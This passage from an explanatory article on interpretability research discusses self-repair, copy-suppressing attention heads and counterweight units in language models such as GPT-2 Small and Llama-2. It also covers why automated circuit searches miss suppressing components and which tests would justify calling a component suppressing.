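| Weaker copy suppression | 0.32 | 33% |
| Other heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.51 | 53% |
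| Final normalization (calculated as the remainder) | 0.14 | 14% |
| Total | 0.97 | 100% |

Copy suppression's share of self-repair is close to the 39% in GPT-2 Small, but it varies. When the researchers ablate 20 or more heads, other components contribute at least twice as much repair as copy suppression does. Self-repair also occurs when they store the weights of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads at low precision instead of zeroing the heads' output.

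Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has one explanation after all, which is that components already oppose each other before anything is removed. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two "core" neurons that account for more than half of the models' ability to tell true statements from false ones. They changed the core neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each later unit then contributed to the right answer. Most responses followed a straight line:

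contribution = baseline + γ × λ

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted intermediate values fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope "counterweights" because they contribute more as the core signal weakens.

This is good evidence that many units respond gradually instead of switching on when something breaks. It doesn't show that every counterweight opposes the right answer in the unmodified model, as two invented cases show:

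| Baseline | γ | Contribution in the unmodified model (λ = 1) | Contribution without the core signal (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both units have the same slope, but only the unit with a baseline of 0 starts out as an opponent, while the other is a backup. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Seven follow the straight line, all with negative slopes, but this does not make them all suppressors. Backup and negative heads also respond to different information, so the claim of a single explanation goes beyond the evidence.

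Normalization also plays a smaller role in some settings than Rushing and Nanda's account might suggest. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalization. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, known backup heads keep about 80% of their increase in importance after freezing normalization, and they become easier to tell apart from other heads.

### What automated searches miss

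Automated circuit searches look for the components a model uses on a task, but they can easily miss suppressing components. For example, a search that removes one component at a time and keeps only those whose removal lowers the logit difference would discard L10H7, because removing that head raises it.

Counting changes in either direction helps, but a search can still miss suppressing heads. Removing L11H10 from the indirect-object circuit has almost no effect while L10H7 is present, so a search that tested L11H10 first would probably discard it.

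O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't depend on a task score. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the head outputs from only ten prompts. Half were normal indirect-object sentences, and half had a third name in place of the repeated one, so they had no clear answer. The autoencoder assigns each head's output one of 200 codes, and the method ranks heads by

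share of distinctive codes = codes that occur only on normal prompts / all codes that occur

O'Neill and Bui report that their method found the negative name movers, which other algorithms had struggled to find. Their comparison includes ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which removes parts of a model as long as a chosen score changes little. Their method recovered the known circuits for three tasks better than ACDC did, except in one comparison of the connections between heads.

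The method detects heads whose output differs between the two kinds of prompt, whether they raise or lower the score. It can therefore find suppressing heads, but researchers still have to measure a head's effect on the logits to know whether it suppresses.

Searches may also miss suppression that is spread over many heads. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B on ordinary web text, but their direct effects were much smaller than those of heads in the smaller models. On indirect-object sentences, the Llama heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. A researcher who used only that task could wrongly conclude that these models have no copy-suppressing heads.

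### Tests that would justify the label

To call a component suppressing, researchers should be able to show the following:

- It lowers the chosen tokens relative to a broad set of alternatives. Measurements should report the right and wrong answers separately.
- The effect holds on new prompts with different words and sentence patterns, and is larger than that of random components from the same layers.
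- Changing the suspected trigger changes the suppression. For copy suppression, this means changing which word earlier layers predict while leaving the text the same.
- Removing the component raises the suppressed tokens when later layers can respond. The result should hold for more than one replacement value, including values that the component normally takes.
- Removing it together with likely substitutes gives a consistent picture. For L11H10, this means testing the head both with and without L10H7.

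None of these tests shows whether the suppression is useful. To find out, researchers have to remove the component, run the model on ordinary text, and measure how the loss changes, both on average and separately for cases where the suppressed token was right and where it was wrong.
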